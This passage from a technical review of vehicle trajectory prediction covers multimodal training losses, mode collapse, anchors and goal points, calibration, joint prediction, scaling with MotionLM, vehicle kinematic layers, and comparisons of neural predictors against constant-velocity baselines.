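Here pₖ is the probability the network gave to trajectory k, and N is the Gaussian density of the recorded position yₜ at time t, given the predicted position μₖₜ and standard deviation σₖₜ.

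For example, a network predicts (29, 1) with a probability of 70% and (27, 11) with 30%, but the recorded car turned left to (26, 12.6). The second trajectory is closer, so training moves it toward the recorded position and raises its probability. The first trajectory keeps its position but becomes less probable. Over many recordings, one output comes to predict each branch.

This can fail if the outputs start in the wrong places. Suppose they start at (28, 5) and (10, 0). The output at (28, 5) is closer to both branches, so every recording trains it and it moves to the midpoint, while the other output never changes. Researchers call this failure *mode collapse*.

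Chai and colleagues reproduced the problem of unused outputs with a simulated intersection where drivers split 30%, 50% and 20% among three paths. In every trial, a network with five outputs and a winner-take-all loss ended up using only one or two of them.

Training on the full mixture is the main alternative. It adds up the probability that all modes together gave to the recording:

loss = −log Σₖ pₖ·Πₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, σₖₜ)

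This negative log-likelihood is a *strictly proper* score, meaning that the true distribution scores better on average than any other forecast. *DD-MDN* (2026) uses it for this reason to predict people's movements. But training on this loss isn't guaranteed to reach the true distribution. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct training on it often collapses the modes into nearly identical trajectories.

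### Anchors and goal points

Chai and colleagues prevent collapse with *anchors*, typical trajectories that stay fixed during training. They cluster recorded trajectories to get the anchors, or space the anchors evenly when clustering produces too many near-duplicates. The network gives each anchor a probability and adjusts its path to fit the scene. Each recorded trajectory trains the prediction for the closest anchor, and because the anchors don't move, left turns always train a left-turn anchor's prediction.

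In the simulated intersection, the network recovered the correct probabilities with three anchors. Chai and colleagues had generated the data to match the method's assumptions, so the test favored it. On real traffic, the average error of the best of five trajectories was 0.63 m with anchors, compared with 0.70 m for winner-take-all training without them.

Predicting several trajectories did not make the most probable one more accurate. The version of the network with 64 anchors had an average error of 1.17 m on its most probable trajectory, the same as a version trained to output only one. The error was lower only for the best of five trajectories, at 0.58 m.

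In any given scene, most fixed anchors are irrelevant, but the network still has to process them. On a one-way street, for example, it still processes the U-turn anchors. *MultiPath++* (2021) therefore learns its anchors during training, as lists of numbers instead of trajectories.

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes goal-based predictors as scoring many candidate endpoints, then filling in a trajectory to each of the best ones. Their accuracy depends heavily on which candidates they consider.

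The Motion Transformer (MTR) combines goals with transformer queries. According to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), it groups all the recorded endpoints into 64 *intention points*, each of which supplies a query. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) describes MTR as a foundation of current research.

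MTR uses the same 64 points in every scene, so some of them land off the road. *ControlMTR* (2024) instead places the points along lanes that the vehicle could legally reach. Its predictions therefore depend more on the map, and no point lies near the path of a driver who makes an illegal turn.

### How far to trust the probabilities

A planner needs a probability for each possible future. Predicted probabilities are *calibrated* if futures given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that calibration has received much less attention than other aspects of uncertainty in motion prediction. Methods that keep a network from predicting the midpoint between possible futures can make calibration worse.

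Some networks generate random futures instead of a fixed set, and train on the distance between the recorded path and the closest of N samples. *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) proved that for large N, the distribution that minimizes this loss is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled to add up to one. If 90% of drivers end up in one region and 10% in another of the same size, the square roots have a ratio of 3 to 1, so the network would give the regions about 75% and 25%.

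The distortion arises because another guess in a region that already has many hardly reduces the error, while one in a region with few occasionally prevents a large miss. It is smaller when N, the number of guesses, is small. Thiede and Brahma partly corrected it afterwards by raising the predicted probabilities to a power and rescaling them.

Winner-take-all training has a different problem, which is that it splits each choice into many similar trajectories when there are 64 outputs and only a few real choices. Wu and colleagues show that it behaves like *k-means*, an algorithm that divides data into groups around their averages. Suppose 60% of drivers go straight and 40% turn left. If the network spreads the straight path over 30 trajectories with 2% each and the left turn over four with 10% each, the five most probable trajectories include all four left turns and only one straight path.

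Wu and colleagues compared several ways to get five trajectories from a network. The table gives the final error of the best of the five.

| Network and dataset | Five most probable of 64 | 64 merged into five | Trained with five outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 8.29 m | 3.05 m | 2.98 m |
| Wayformer, Waymo | 10.99 m | 4.97 m | 3.71 m |
| MTR, nuScenes | 5.37 m | 2.85 m | 2.94 m |
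| MTR, Waymo | 6.34 m | 3.55 m | 3.39 m |

Merging means grouping nearby trajectories and averaging each group, weighted by probability. This greatly reduced the error, which shows that the 64 trajectories included good predictions that could not be identified from their individual probabilities. But merging can also combine distinct paths into one. It raised Wayformer's miss rate on Waymo's data from 70% to 76%.

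Wu and colleagues' other remedy keeps the predicted trajectories and retrains only their probabilities, dividing the credit for each recorded path among all the predictions near it. This lowered Wayformer's error from 8.29 to 5.70 m on nuScenes, but only from 10.99 to 10.37 m on Waymo's data. If the planner always needs the same number of trajectories, they recommend training the network to produce that many.

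Zhou and colleagues address duplicate trajectories by having their network generate the modes one after another, taking the earlier ones into account each time. The loss rewards the network for matching the recording with as early a mode as possible. The confidence scores don't have to add up to one, because Zhou and colleagues consider a correct ranking sufficient for planning. However, a planner that weighs a small risk of collision against a long delay needs actual probabilities.

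Even well-calibrated modes can give the wrong collision risk. *CoSel* (2026) tests a predictor on 22 simulated routes. The probabilities of its modes were off by about one percentage point on average, but the collision risks estimated from its predictions were off by seven to eight points. With additional data from roadside sensors, 57% of the paths with a predicted risk of 75% led to a collision. With only the ego vehicle's sensors, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero led to a collision, possibly with a road user that the sensors had not detected.

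### Predicting several vehicles together

Probabilities for individual vehicles don't determine which futures occur together. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and each has a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although in practice one yields to the other.

A *joint* prediction instead assigns probabilities to combinations of futures, one for each road user. Listing every combination becomes impractical, since eight vehicles with six modes each have 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. *Scene Transformer* (2021) can make separate predictions for each road user or, with a different loss, joint predictions in which each mode contains a future for every road user.

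*MotionLM* builds the combined future step by step, as a language model generates text. Every half second, it chooses one of 169 *tokens* for each vehicle, each pairing one of 13 options in one direction with one of 13 in the other. The zero token repeats the vehicle's previous displacement, and the other tokens lengthen, shorten or bend it. A sequence of zeros therefore reproduces the constant-velocity model, so the network only has to predict departures from it.

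At each step, the model chooses a token for each vehicle that depends on the earlier tokens of all the others, so a car can brake in response to the car ahead. Within a step, the model chooses each vehicle's token independently. *MotionLM* justifies this by noting that drivers generally need at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car in front brakes.

This approach needs neither anchors nor a winner-take-all loss. Training raises the probability of each recorded token. At the fork, half of the recordings continue with a straight token and half with one that bends left. If the network gives each token a probability of 50%, the average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.92 for an 80–20 split. Putting any probability on a token between them would raise the loss, so training does not push the network toward the midpoint.

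When a network generates a trajectory as a sequence of tokens, an early mistake affects all later tokens, and one pass gives only one possible future. The software has to generate many futures and group them into a few modes, whose probabilities depend on the grouping. *SMART* (2024) also generates the motion of several vehicles by predicting tokens, and argues that goal candidates and learned queries use much more memory and time.

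### More data and computing power

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo tested how much this kind of model improves with scale. They used 447,000 hours of recordings from human-driven vehicles, about 350 times as much as nuPlan, and trained 84 networks based on *MotionLM*, with 0.9 million to 118 million weights. Each network received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users.

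Baniodeh and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily as computation increased. Their results suggest that the best use of ten times more computation is to make the network about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times more examples. The best network for a given amount of computation was about 50 times smaller than a comparable language model. Small networks are an advantage in a car, where predictions have to be fast. The researchers suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge than language, and that much of the driving data is uneventful, so learning the rare cases takes more data.

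The improvement slowed at the largest scales. Part of the remaining loss may come from choices that no predictor could foresee, such as which way a driver will turn. Other possible causes are overlapping training examples and the limited description of the scene that the network receives. The study could not separate these causes, so it doesn't establish how predictable traffic is.

Networks with lower loss also had smaller distance errors and drove better in simulation. To test their driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the networks to plan a path for the ego vehicle along a given route. They counted a failure when the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computation failed in fewer scenarios. All the networks had the same basic design, so these results don't show that the more accurate of two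 different designs will also drive better.

Recordings of other vehicles were useful for planning too. Networks trained without the ego vehicle's trajectories could still predict them. Ten miles of observing other vehicles were about as useful as two to three miles of the ego vehicle's driving. Waymo's vehicles made all the observations, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

### Separate predictors and end-to-end driving

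Waymo's experiment shows that nearly the same network can predict other vehicles and plan for the ego vehicle. *End-to-end* systems go further and train perception, prediction and planning together. The main argument for them is that a separate predictor receives only what the perception software passes on, usually positions, speeds and outlines, so it may miss useful cues such as a driver's glance over the shoulder. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this loss of information limits their own networks, but leave open whether end-to-end training would help.

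A system trained end to end can still have a distinct predictor. Zhou and colleagues describe two research systems, UniAD and VAD, as optimizing prediction and planning jointly. *CoSel*, an end-to-end system published in November 2026, has a distinct predictor, so its researchers could measure the calibration of the modes. If a system outputs only the ego vehicle's path, engineers have no predictions about other vehicles to compare with what those vehicles did.

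These studies don't settle whether vehicles in commercial service still use a separate predictor. Nayakanti and colleagues report that Waymo tested Wayformer on real automated vehicles, but a test in 2022 is weak evidence of what software passenger vehicles use in late 2026.

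## Building vehicle physics into a learned predictor

A network that outputs positions can put each one anywhere, so nothing in its design stops the predicted car from sliding sideways or turning on the spot. Song, Luan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning*, measured how often networks predict paths that no car could drive. They used Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, and drew a smooth curve through each three-second prediction. They counted a path as infeasible if its curve bent more tightly than a circle of 3 m radius at any point. This limit is lenient, because an ordinary sedan needs a radius of 4.5 to 6 m to turn.

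All the unconstrained learned models tested often predicted infeasible paths. The infeasible share was 16.5% for LaneGCN (one of the most accurate networks of the time), 43.5% for an LSTM baseline and 86.4% for a nearest-neighbor baseline. A constant-velocity model predicted no infeasible paths because its paths are straight.

Many infeasible paths have only small position errors. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, found that most of their infeasible paths came from slow or stopping vehicles. At 10 m/s and ten positions per second, consecutive positions are 1 m apart, and the middle one of three has to be 17 cm out of line with the other two before the circle through them has a radius under 3 m. At 1 m/s, the positions are 10 cm apart, and 1.7 mm is enough.

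The jitter matters because a planner needs each car's outline as well as its center. Software usually calculates a predicted car's heading from the direction between consecutive positions. If two positions are 10 cm apart and one is 2 cm out of line, the heading swings by 11°, which moves the front of a 4.5 m car sideways by over 40 cm.

### Predicting accelerations and steering angles

Cui and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving unit, put a bicycle model at the output of a network. For each tenth of a second, the network predicts an acceleration a and a steering angle γ instead of a position. The output layer then moves the car forward from its current state, using these rates of change:

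position: v·cos(ψ + β) along x and v·sin(ψ + β) along y

heading: (v/lr)·sin β

speed: a

with β = arctan(lr·tan γ / (lf + lr))

Here v is the speed, ψ is the heading, and lf and lr are the distances from the car's center to its front and rear axles. The angle β is the difference between the car's heading and the direction its center moves. The layer clips accelerations to 8 m/s² and steering angles to 45°. For a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase, the steering limit gives a minimum turning radius of about 3 m.

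The equations are differentiable, so training can trace an error in a predicted position back to the accelerations and steering angles that caused it. Training therefore doesn't require recorded steering angles, which the ego vehicle couldn't measure on other cars.

Cui and colleagues tested the layer on 240 hours of driving in several US cities, leaving out stationary vehicles. They scored the most probable of three trajectories.

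| Predictor | Position error, 3 s | Position error, 6 s | Heading error, 6 s | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, no learning | 3.99 m | 10.58 m | 18.9° | 0% |
| Network, free positions | 1.34 m | 4.25 m | 7.7° | 26% |
| Network, one constant acceleration | 1.37 m | 4.39 m | 31.4° | 21% |
| Network, bicycle model | 1.34 m | 4.21 m | 4.9° | 0% |

The bicycle model removed every infeasible path and cut the heading error by 36%. It reduced the six-second position error by only 4 cm, so nearly all the gain in position accuracy over the Kalman filter came from learning.

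The third row shows that a motion model can also be too rigid. That network used one constant acceleration for all six seconds, and in one example it predicted that a stopping car would reverse. A network with a CTRA model at its output had a position error of 4.61 m, which was worse than predicting positions without a motion model. Cui and colleagues suggest that both models are too constrained for complex maneuvers.

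### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Later studies report larger gains, but the models they compare differ in several ways. *X-TRACK* (Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn, 2025) compares two versions of a highway predictor. One outputs positions directly, and the other outputs accelerations and yaw rates, clipped to 9 m/s² and about 71° per second, which a kinematic layer converts into positions. With the kinematic layer, the RMSE on highD fell from 0.48 to 0.10 m at one second and from 3.17 to 2.16 m at five seconds.

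An error of half a meter after one second is large for a highway, where cars barely change speed in that time. A likely reason is the coordinate system, whose origin is the car's position at the start of the three-second history. At 30 m/s, the car is already 90 m from the origin when the prediction begins. The version with free positions has to learn the car's current position, whereas the kinematic layer starts from that position. One version also gets positions, speeds and accelerations as inputs, while the other gets only accelerations and yaw rates. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the vehicle physics.

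Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2025), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction*, come closer to isolating the effect of adding vehicle physics. On Argoverse, their network had an average error of 2.2 m over three seconds when it output positions. When it output accelerations and yaw rates for a CTRA model, the error was 1.67 m if it predicted all three seconds at once and 1.60 m if it predicted one second at a time.

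They also tried a version that outputs only forward and sideways velocities, which puts no limit on how sharply a car can turn. Its errors were 1.73 and 1.66 m. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from predicting velocities instead of positions, and one tenth from the turning model. The gain from predicting velocities may not carry over to other networks. The version with free positions was weak, with a higher error than an older LSTM baseline (2.15 m), and Cui and colleagues found no benefit from predicting velocities.

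Fertig and colleagues also showed that a motion model doesn't by itself keep accelerations realistic. In one version of their network, the largest acceleration predicted in each scene ranged from −34 to 138 m/s² (about 14 times gravity). The predicted positions can still look reasonable, because opposite errors cancel. A car that accelerates at 30 m/s² for a tenth of a second and then brakes equally hard for another tenth ends up only 30 cm further along than if it had held its speed.

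A training penalty for accelerations outside a realistic range narrowed the spread to between −1.2 and 5.4 m/s². A penalty makes unrealistic values rarer in training but can't rule them out on new data, as clipping does in the networks of Cui and colleagues and Chugh and colleagues.

### Using physics for uncertainty and for unfamiliar cities

A kinematic layer can also convert uncertainty about what the driver will do into uncertainty about where the car will be. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) extended X-TRACK to output a mean and a variance for each acceleration and yaw rate. The software draws many samples from each of several separately trained networks and runs them through the kinematic layer, so differences between the networks' predictions add to the uncertainty. Averaging these predictions lowered the five-second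 RMSE on highD from 2.16 to 1.87 m.

Chugh and Dorn then used *conformal prediction*, which measures errors on held-out recordings and rescales the predicted ellipses until they contain the true position in a chosen share of cases. With a target of 95%, the ellipses contained 95.4% of the positions in the test set. That figure is an average over all the traffic tested, and coverage can be lower for some kinds of maneuver. The correlation between a prediction's estimated uncertainty and its error was only 0.33, so a larger ellipse only weakly indicates a larger error.

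Another reason to include physics is that the equations of motion for a car are the same in every city, while lane widths and road layouts vary. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bicycle model to make rough trajectories, which a transformer then adjusts to the scene. Its predictor, trained on Pittsburgh recordings from nuPlan, was more accurate than the comparison networks on nuScenes, which covers Boston and Singapore. However, the transformer's last step outputs positions that the bicycle model doesn't constrain, so the physics influences the path without guaranteeing that a car could drive it. The network also includes a method for ignoring city-specific map features, which may account for part of the gain.

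### A network inside a Kalman filter

Mercat and colleagues built a network into the Kalman filter itself. Their filter tracks position, velocity and acceleration. In each prediction step, an LSTM reads the filter's current state and supplies a command u, which is a jerk (a rate of change of acceleration), and the size q of the likely error in that command:

X → A·X + B·u

P → A·P·Aᵀ + B·q·qᵀ·Bᵀ

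The matrix B converts a jerk into changes in position, velocity and acceleration. The value of q depends on the car's motion, unlike the fixed process noise of the constant-velocity filter. A car in steady traffic can therefore get a smaller uncertainty ellipse than a braking car.

The researchers compared this filter with a plain LSTM on NGSIM. Neither received any information about neighboring cars.

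| Five seconds ahead | RMSE | Mean distance (FDE) | NLL | Miss rate (2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity filter | 6.70 m | 4.99 m | 4.44 | 71% |
| Plain LSTM | 6.26 m | 4.66 m | 3.79 | 71% |
| LSTM inside the filter | 5.95 m | 4.56 m | 3.73 | 71% |

The filter structure made the LSTM slightly more accurate, lowering its RMSE by 0.31 m. All three predictors missed equally often, so the improvement came mainly from making large errors smaller. Accounting for neighboring cars lowered the RMSE of Deo and Trivedi's network by far more, 1.90 m.

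The filter gives the predicted car inertia, but it treats forward and sideways acceleration separately, so it could still predict a car moving sideways. Mercat and colleagues also tried a bicycle model, but training became unstable and often produced invalid values. They got the model to work with careful initialization and a staged training schedule, although its error estimates fitted less well than those of the simpler model.

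### Letting a network choose among drivable paths

Song and colleagues avoid infeasible paths by generating trajectories without the network. Their system, PRIME, first searches the map for lanes the car could follow and finds about three routes per car. For each route, it combines 35 final speeds with nine final sideways positions to make 315 smooth trajectories. It discards those that exceed limits on speed, acceleration or curvature, and the network scores the rest.

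None of PRIME's predictions failed the 3 m test, and its miss rate with six trajectories was 11.5%, the lowest of the methods compared (LaneGCN's was 16.3%). But its minADE was 1.22 m, compared with 0.87 m for LaneGCN. PRIME's trajectories often ended near the right place but had the wrong path or timing. One likely reason is that PRIME sets the car's initial acceleration and turn rate to zero, because Argoverse's positions are too noisy to estimate them reliably. If the car is already braking, every candidate trajectory starts with the wrong acceleration.

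Like ControlMTR's lane-based goal points, PRIME's candidates also leave out drivers who make illegal turns.

### Blending a network with filter-based candidates

Kim and Kong (2026), in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates*, keep an existing network and add physics-based alternatives to its output. An extended Kalman filter estimates the car's state, and a simple motion model projects it forward in five ways:

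- at constant velocity
- speeding up by at least 1.5 m/s²
- slowing down by at least 2 m/s²
- turning left at 0.18 radians (about 10°) per second or more
- turning right at the same rate or more

A small second network gives each of these candidates and the original prediction a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The final prediction is the weighted average of all six.

The original network is Trajectron++, a 2020 predictor that uses a map, neighboring vehicles and the ego vehicle's planned path. Kim and Kong left its weights unchanged and tested the combination on nuScenes over six prediction steps, or three seconds. The average error fell from 0.90 to 0.78 m and the final error from 1.86 to 1.59 m.

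| Candidate | Average error | Share of cases where it was best | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.90 m | 23% | 27% |
| Constant velocity | 1.18 m | 50% | 49% |
| Slowing down | 1.98 m | 12% | 11% |
| Speeding up | 3.31 m | 7% | 6% |
| Left turn | 1.69 m | 3% | 3% |
| Right turn | 1.70 m | 3% | 3% |

The constant-velocity candidate was the best of the six in half of all cases, but its average error was higher than the network's. Its errors were small for the many cars that held their speed and direction, and large for the rest.

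At least one of the five physics-based candidates was more accurate than the network in 77% of cases. That comparison favors physics, because it sets the best of five candidates, chosen with hindsight, against a single network prediction. The blended prediction, which uses no hindsight, was more accurate than the network in 68% of cases. Always choosing the best of the six predictions would give an average error of 0.50 m, so blending achieved about three tenths of the possible reduction in error.

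A better explanation for the gain than physical feasibility is that the candidates correct the network's guesses about speed and direction. Kim and Kong present the candidates as a remedy for networks that fail to predict physically feasible motion, but Trajectron++ already has vehicle dynamics built in, as Chugh and Dorn note. Averaging feasible candidates can also produce an infeasible path, because a blend of the straight and left-turn candidates runs between the two, like the midpoint at the fork.

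The gain was far smaller on other networks. Blending lowered the average error of CMT (2025) by 2.0%, LAformer (2024) by 1.7% and AgentFormer (2021) by 0.5%. The AgentFormer figure is for the best of five trajectories, where extra candidates have less to correct. The 14% gain on Trajectron++ therefore probably depends on weaknesses of that network, and 2% or less is a better estimate of the gain on a newer one.

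### Simple motion models can predict better

In *Evaluation of Differentially Constrained Motion Models for Graph-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues (2023) tested whether vehicle physics makes predictions more accurate by putting different motion models at the output of one network. If it does, a bicycle model should beat an *integrator*, which adds up changes along two fixed axes and lets a car move in any direction, with no heading and no limit on turning. They predicted five seconds ahead on highD and on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts.

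| Motion model | What the network controls | Average error, highways | Average error, roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | Velocity | 0.25 m | 0.99 m |
| Double integrator | Acceleration | 0.28 m | 0.99 m |
| Triple integrator | Jerk | 0.32 m | 1.45 m |
| Unicycle | Yaw rate and acceleration | 0.28 m | 1.29 m |
| Bicycle | Steering angle and acceleration | 0.28 m | 1.24 m |
| Constant velocity, no network | Nothing | 1.49 m | 6.49 m |

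On highways, the choice of motion model hardly mattered. On roundabouts, where cars turn constantly and a model of turning should help most, the bicycle model's error was 25% higher than that of the single and double integrators. Two other models that include heading had even larger errors, 1.38 and 1.48 m. When the network learned its own equations of motion, the error was 0.98 or 0.99 m, no real improvement on the integrators.

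One possible reason is that heading errors are harder to correct with a bicycle model. If the model turns too early, the car points the wrong way and its later positions drift until it steers back. An integrator can move the next position sideways. Mercat and colleagues had trouble training a bicycle model, which suggests that such models are also harder to fit.

The method for calculating each step mattered even more than the motion model. *Forward Euler*, the simplest method, keeps the car moving in its initial direction for the whole step. On a circle of 50 m radius at 10 m/s, with steps of 0.2 s, this puts the car about 1 m off after five seconds. *Heun's method* averages the motion at the start and end of each step, and its error is under 1 cm. A network can learn to compensate for some of the error, but switching from Euler to Heun still cut the average error on roundabouts from 1.82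 to 1.23 m for the bicycle model and from 1.50 to 0.97 m for the double integrator.

These results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues, whose bicycle model improved headings and removed infeasible paths but barely changed the position error. Westny and colleagues found that the integrators predicted positions best, but they did not score headings. A planner that needs accurate outlines of turning cars may still do better with a bicycle model.

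### What a motion constraint guarantees

A bicycle model with clipped controls guarantees that a car starting from the estimated state could follow the predicted path without exceeding the control limits. The guarantee is weaker at high speed. X-TRACK's yaw-rate limit of 71° per second is reasonable in a parking lot, but at 30 m/s it allows a sideways acceleration of 37 m/s², about four times what ordinary tires can provide. Ruling out such turns requires limiting the product of speed and yaw rate.

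The constraint doesn't help the network choose the right path. The car traveling at 50 km/h, 40 m from a red light, could stop at the line or drive through it while staying well within the limits. Only the traffic light and the habits of other drivers indicate which is more likely. Song and colleagues also point out that a kinematic layer doesn't keep the predicted car on the road.

On a freeway, where most of the prediction error is along the road, the limits exclude very little. A car at 30 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 9 m/s² could be anywhere between 50 and 262 m ahead after five seconds. Tighter limits would narrow that range but would also exclude emergency braking, which is the most important maneuver to anticipate when planning.

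Kinematic models leave out skidding, so a predictor constrained by one may be unable to output the real path of a car that slides on ice or that another vehicle pushes sideways.

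## Comparing learned and physics-based predictors on recorded traffic

Published gains of learned predictors over physics-based models vary widely, partly because the comparisons differ in ways unrelated to learning. A fair comparison requires testing both predictors on the same scenes, allowing each the same number of trajectories, and using a physics-based model that someone has tried to make accurate. Results should also be reported separately for different maneuvers and types of road user, since the simpler model may be better for some of them even if it is worse on average. The network should be trained several times, because two training runs on the same data produce networks with different errors.

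### A small network against constant velocity

Gadzhiev and Morochko met these conditions in a comparison published in November 2026. They used the official test split of Argoverse 2, which has 24,984 scenes. In each scene, a predictor receives five seconds of one road user's motion and predicts the next six. None of their predictors received a map or any information about nearby road users.

The constant-velocity (CV) model took its velocity from the last two positions, and the constant-acceleration (CA) model used the last three. The network was a single-layer LSTM trained on 50,000 other scenes. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained it ten times with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. They wrote down their hypotheses before processing any data.

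| Predictor | Average error (ADE) | Final error (FDE) | Over 2 m off after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration | 10.24 m | 30.44 m | 97% |
| Constant velocity | 4.40 m | 11.62 m | 85% |
| Network, own history only | 3.11 m | 8.25 m | 81% |

The network's average error was 29% lower than the constant-velocity model's. Variation between training runs can't explain this gap, because the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.3% of the mean. The constant-acceleration model did badly because noise in the positions produces large errors in the estimated acceleration.

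The network reduced the typical error but prevented few misses, meaning predictions that end more than 2 m from the true position. It still missed in about 81% of cases, and Gadzhiev and Morochko consider it not ready for use in a planner.

A network can also be less accurate than a constant-velocity (CV) model if its input is in an unsuitable form. In an early trial, Gadzhiev and Morochko gave their network only positions as input. Its average error on the validation scenes was 12.3 m, compared with 4.3 m for the CV model, because it had not learned to use the vehicle's velocity. They then added the displacement since the previous position as an input and used this version for the main tests.

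The longer history accounts for part of the gain. A network given only the last five positions, covering 0.4 s, had an average error of 3.62 m, achieving about three fifths of the full network's improvement over constant velocity.

The main purpose of the experiment was to test sparser histories, since vehicles that broadcast their positions by radio do so one to ten times a second. With one position per second, the average error was 3.75 m for a network trained on such histories and 5.09 m for the CV model. A network trained on ten positions per second had an error of 4.18 m when software filled the gaps with evenly spaced points on straight lines. Without the filling, its error was 38 m, because it processed each one-second displacement as a tenth of a second's movement, as if every car were going ten times its actual speed.

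### Straight roads, turns and pedestrians

The network's advantage was about the same on straight roads as on turns. Gadzhiev and Morochko had expected it to fall below 5% on straight roads with one or two positions per second, and to stay above 5% on turns. The table compares the network with the better of the two physics-based models. The ranges cover histories with one to ten positions per second.

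| Group | Test scenes | Network's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (heading changes by under 15°) | 18,518 | 27–30% lower |
| Turn (over 45°) | 3,213 | 24–27% lower |
| Vehicles | 22,932 | 27–30% lower |
| Pedestrians | 1,589 | 8–24% higher |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | 463 | No clear difference |

One possible explanation is that cars driving straight still change speed. A car that brakes for a red light counts as driving straight, and a network can learn how drivers typically slow down and pull away. Gadzhiev and Morochko did not measure changes in speed, so their study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the NGSIM results, where most of the CV model's error was along the road.

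Similar percentages can correspond to very different errors in meters. With one position per second, the average error on turns was 8.5 m for the CV model and about 6.7 m for the network, far above their averages over all scenes. The grouping also depends on what each road user did after the prediction, so an automated vehicle couldn't use it to choose between the two models.

For pedestrians, the constant-velocity model was more accurate than the network, with an average error of about 0.8 m. This may be partly because Gadzhiev and Morochko trained one network for all road users without giving it the type of road user as an input. Vehicles made up 92% of the test scenes and have much larger errors in meters, so training mostly reduced the errors for vehicles.

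### An earlier warning from pedestrian prediction

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues had already found that a constant-velocity model could beat the leading networks at predicting pedestrian motion (*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, 2019). They used recordings of 1,950 people in five places, including a university campus and shopping streets. They trained each network on recordings from four places and tested how well it predicted motion 4.8 s ahead in the fifth.

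Two of the published networks, Social GAN and SoPhie, generate random predictions, and their developers had scored only the best of 20. Schöller and colleagues therefore made a second CV model that also produces 20 predictions, each with the pedestrian's heading rotated by a random angle (standard deviation 25°).

| Predictor | Predictions | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
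| RED (network) | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (network) | 1 | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Constant velocity, random headings | Best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN (network) | Best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| SoPhie (network) | Best of 20 | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

In the best-of-20 comparison, Social GAN was more accurate than the CV model in three of the five places, so the result is less clear than it looks from the averages.

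The networks did poorly partly because they had learned which way people walk in the training scenes. In the recording outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the main direction in the other four recordings. A simple network's average error on the hotel recording fell from 1.59 m to 0.30 m when Schöller and colleagues gave it displacements instead of positions and rotated the training paths at random. The constant-velocity model's error was 0.27 m.

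With this improved training, the simple network's average error over all five places was 0.41 m when it received only the latest displacement and 0.42 m when it received eight past positions. Giving it the true future paths of the 12 nearest pedestrians did not reduce the average error either.

These results don't carry over to vehicles. A longer history helped on Argoverse 2, and including neighboring cars greatly reduced the error on NGSIM. Schöller and colleagues themselves suggested that interactions involving vehicles might be much more predictable, because vehicles move in highly structured surroundings.

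### What counts as a constant-velocity model

The name "constant velocity" doesn't fully specify a model. Mercat and colleagues point out that if the state includes a steering angle, the model could hold that angle constant or set it to zero. At constant speed, the model predicts an arc if it holds the angle constant and a straight line if it sets the angle to zero.

The way a physics-based model estimates velocity can affect its error more than replacing the model with a network. In the test by Gadzhiev and Morochko described earlier, averaging velocity over the whole history raised the CV model's error on validation vehicles from 4.65 to 8.35 m. If the network's error on these vehicles is 30% lower than the CV model's original error, as it was on the test set, it is about 3.3 m. The same network would then appear 61% better than the CV model that averages velocity.

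In the original Argoverse 2 paper, Wilson and colleagues report an error of 7.75 m for their constant-velocity baseline but don't explain how they estimate velocity. The baseline for the older Argoverse dataset averages velocity over the whole history, so Gadzhiev and Morochko think the Argoverse 2 baseline probably does too. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 7.75 m figure comes from a preliminary version of the dataset and includes motorcyclists. Even so, gains measured against it probably overstate what learning adds.

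Having few examples can also lead to the wrong choice of physics-based model. For turns with one position per second, Gadzhiev and Morochko chose the constant-acceleration model because it was slightly better on 648 validation turns. On the test set it was worse than the constant-velocity model, with an error of 9.13 m against 8.50 m. If they had used the constant-velocity model as the reference, the network's advantage would have been 21% instead of 27%.

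### Training noise and input settings

A 29% gap is easy to distinguish from noise, but two good networks often differ by much less. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such results vary. It divided Argoverse 2 into nine parts and trained each of four networks nine times, each time testing it on a different part.

In a single run on the official split, a network called FJMP was better than Wayformer at predicting several road users together. The best of its six joint predictions had a final error of 3.73 m, compared with 3.87 m for Wayformer's best. Over the nine runs, FJMP's results varied so much that either network could be more accurate. The results of a third network, AutoBot, also varied a lot, while Wayformer's varied little. Each run changed both the seed and the data, so the variation reflects the two combined.

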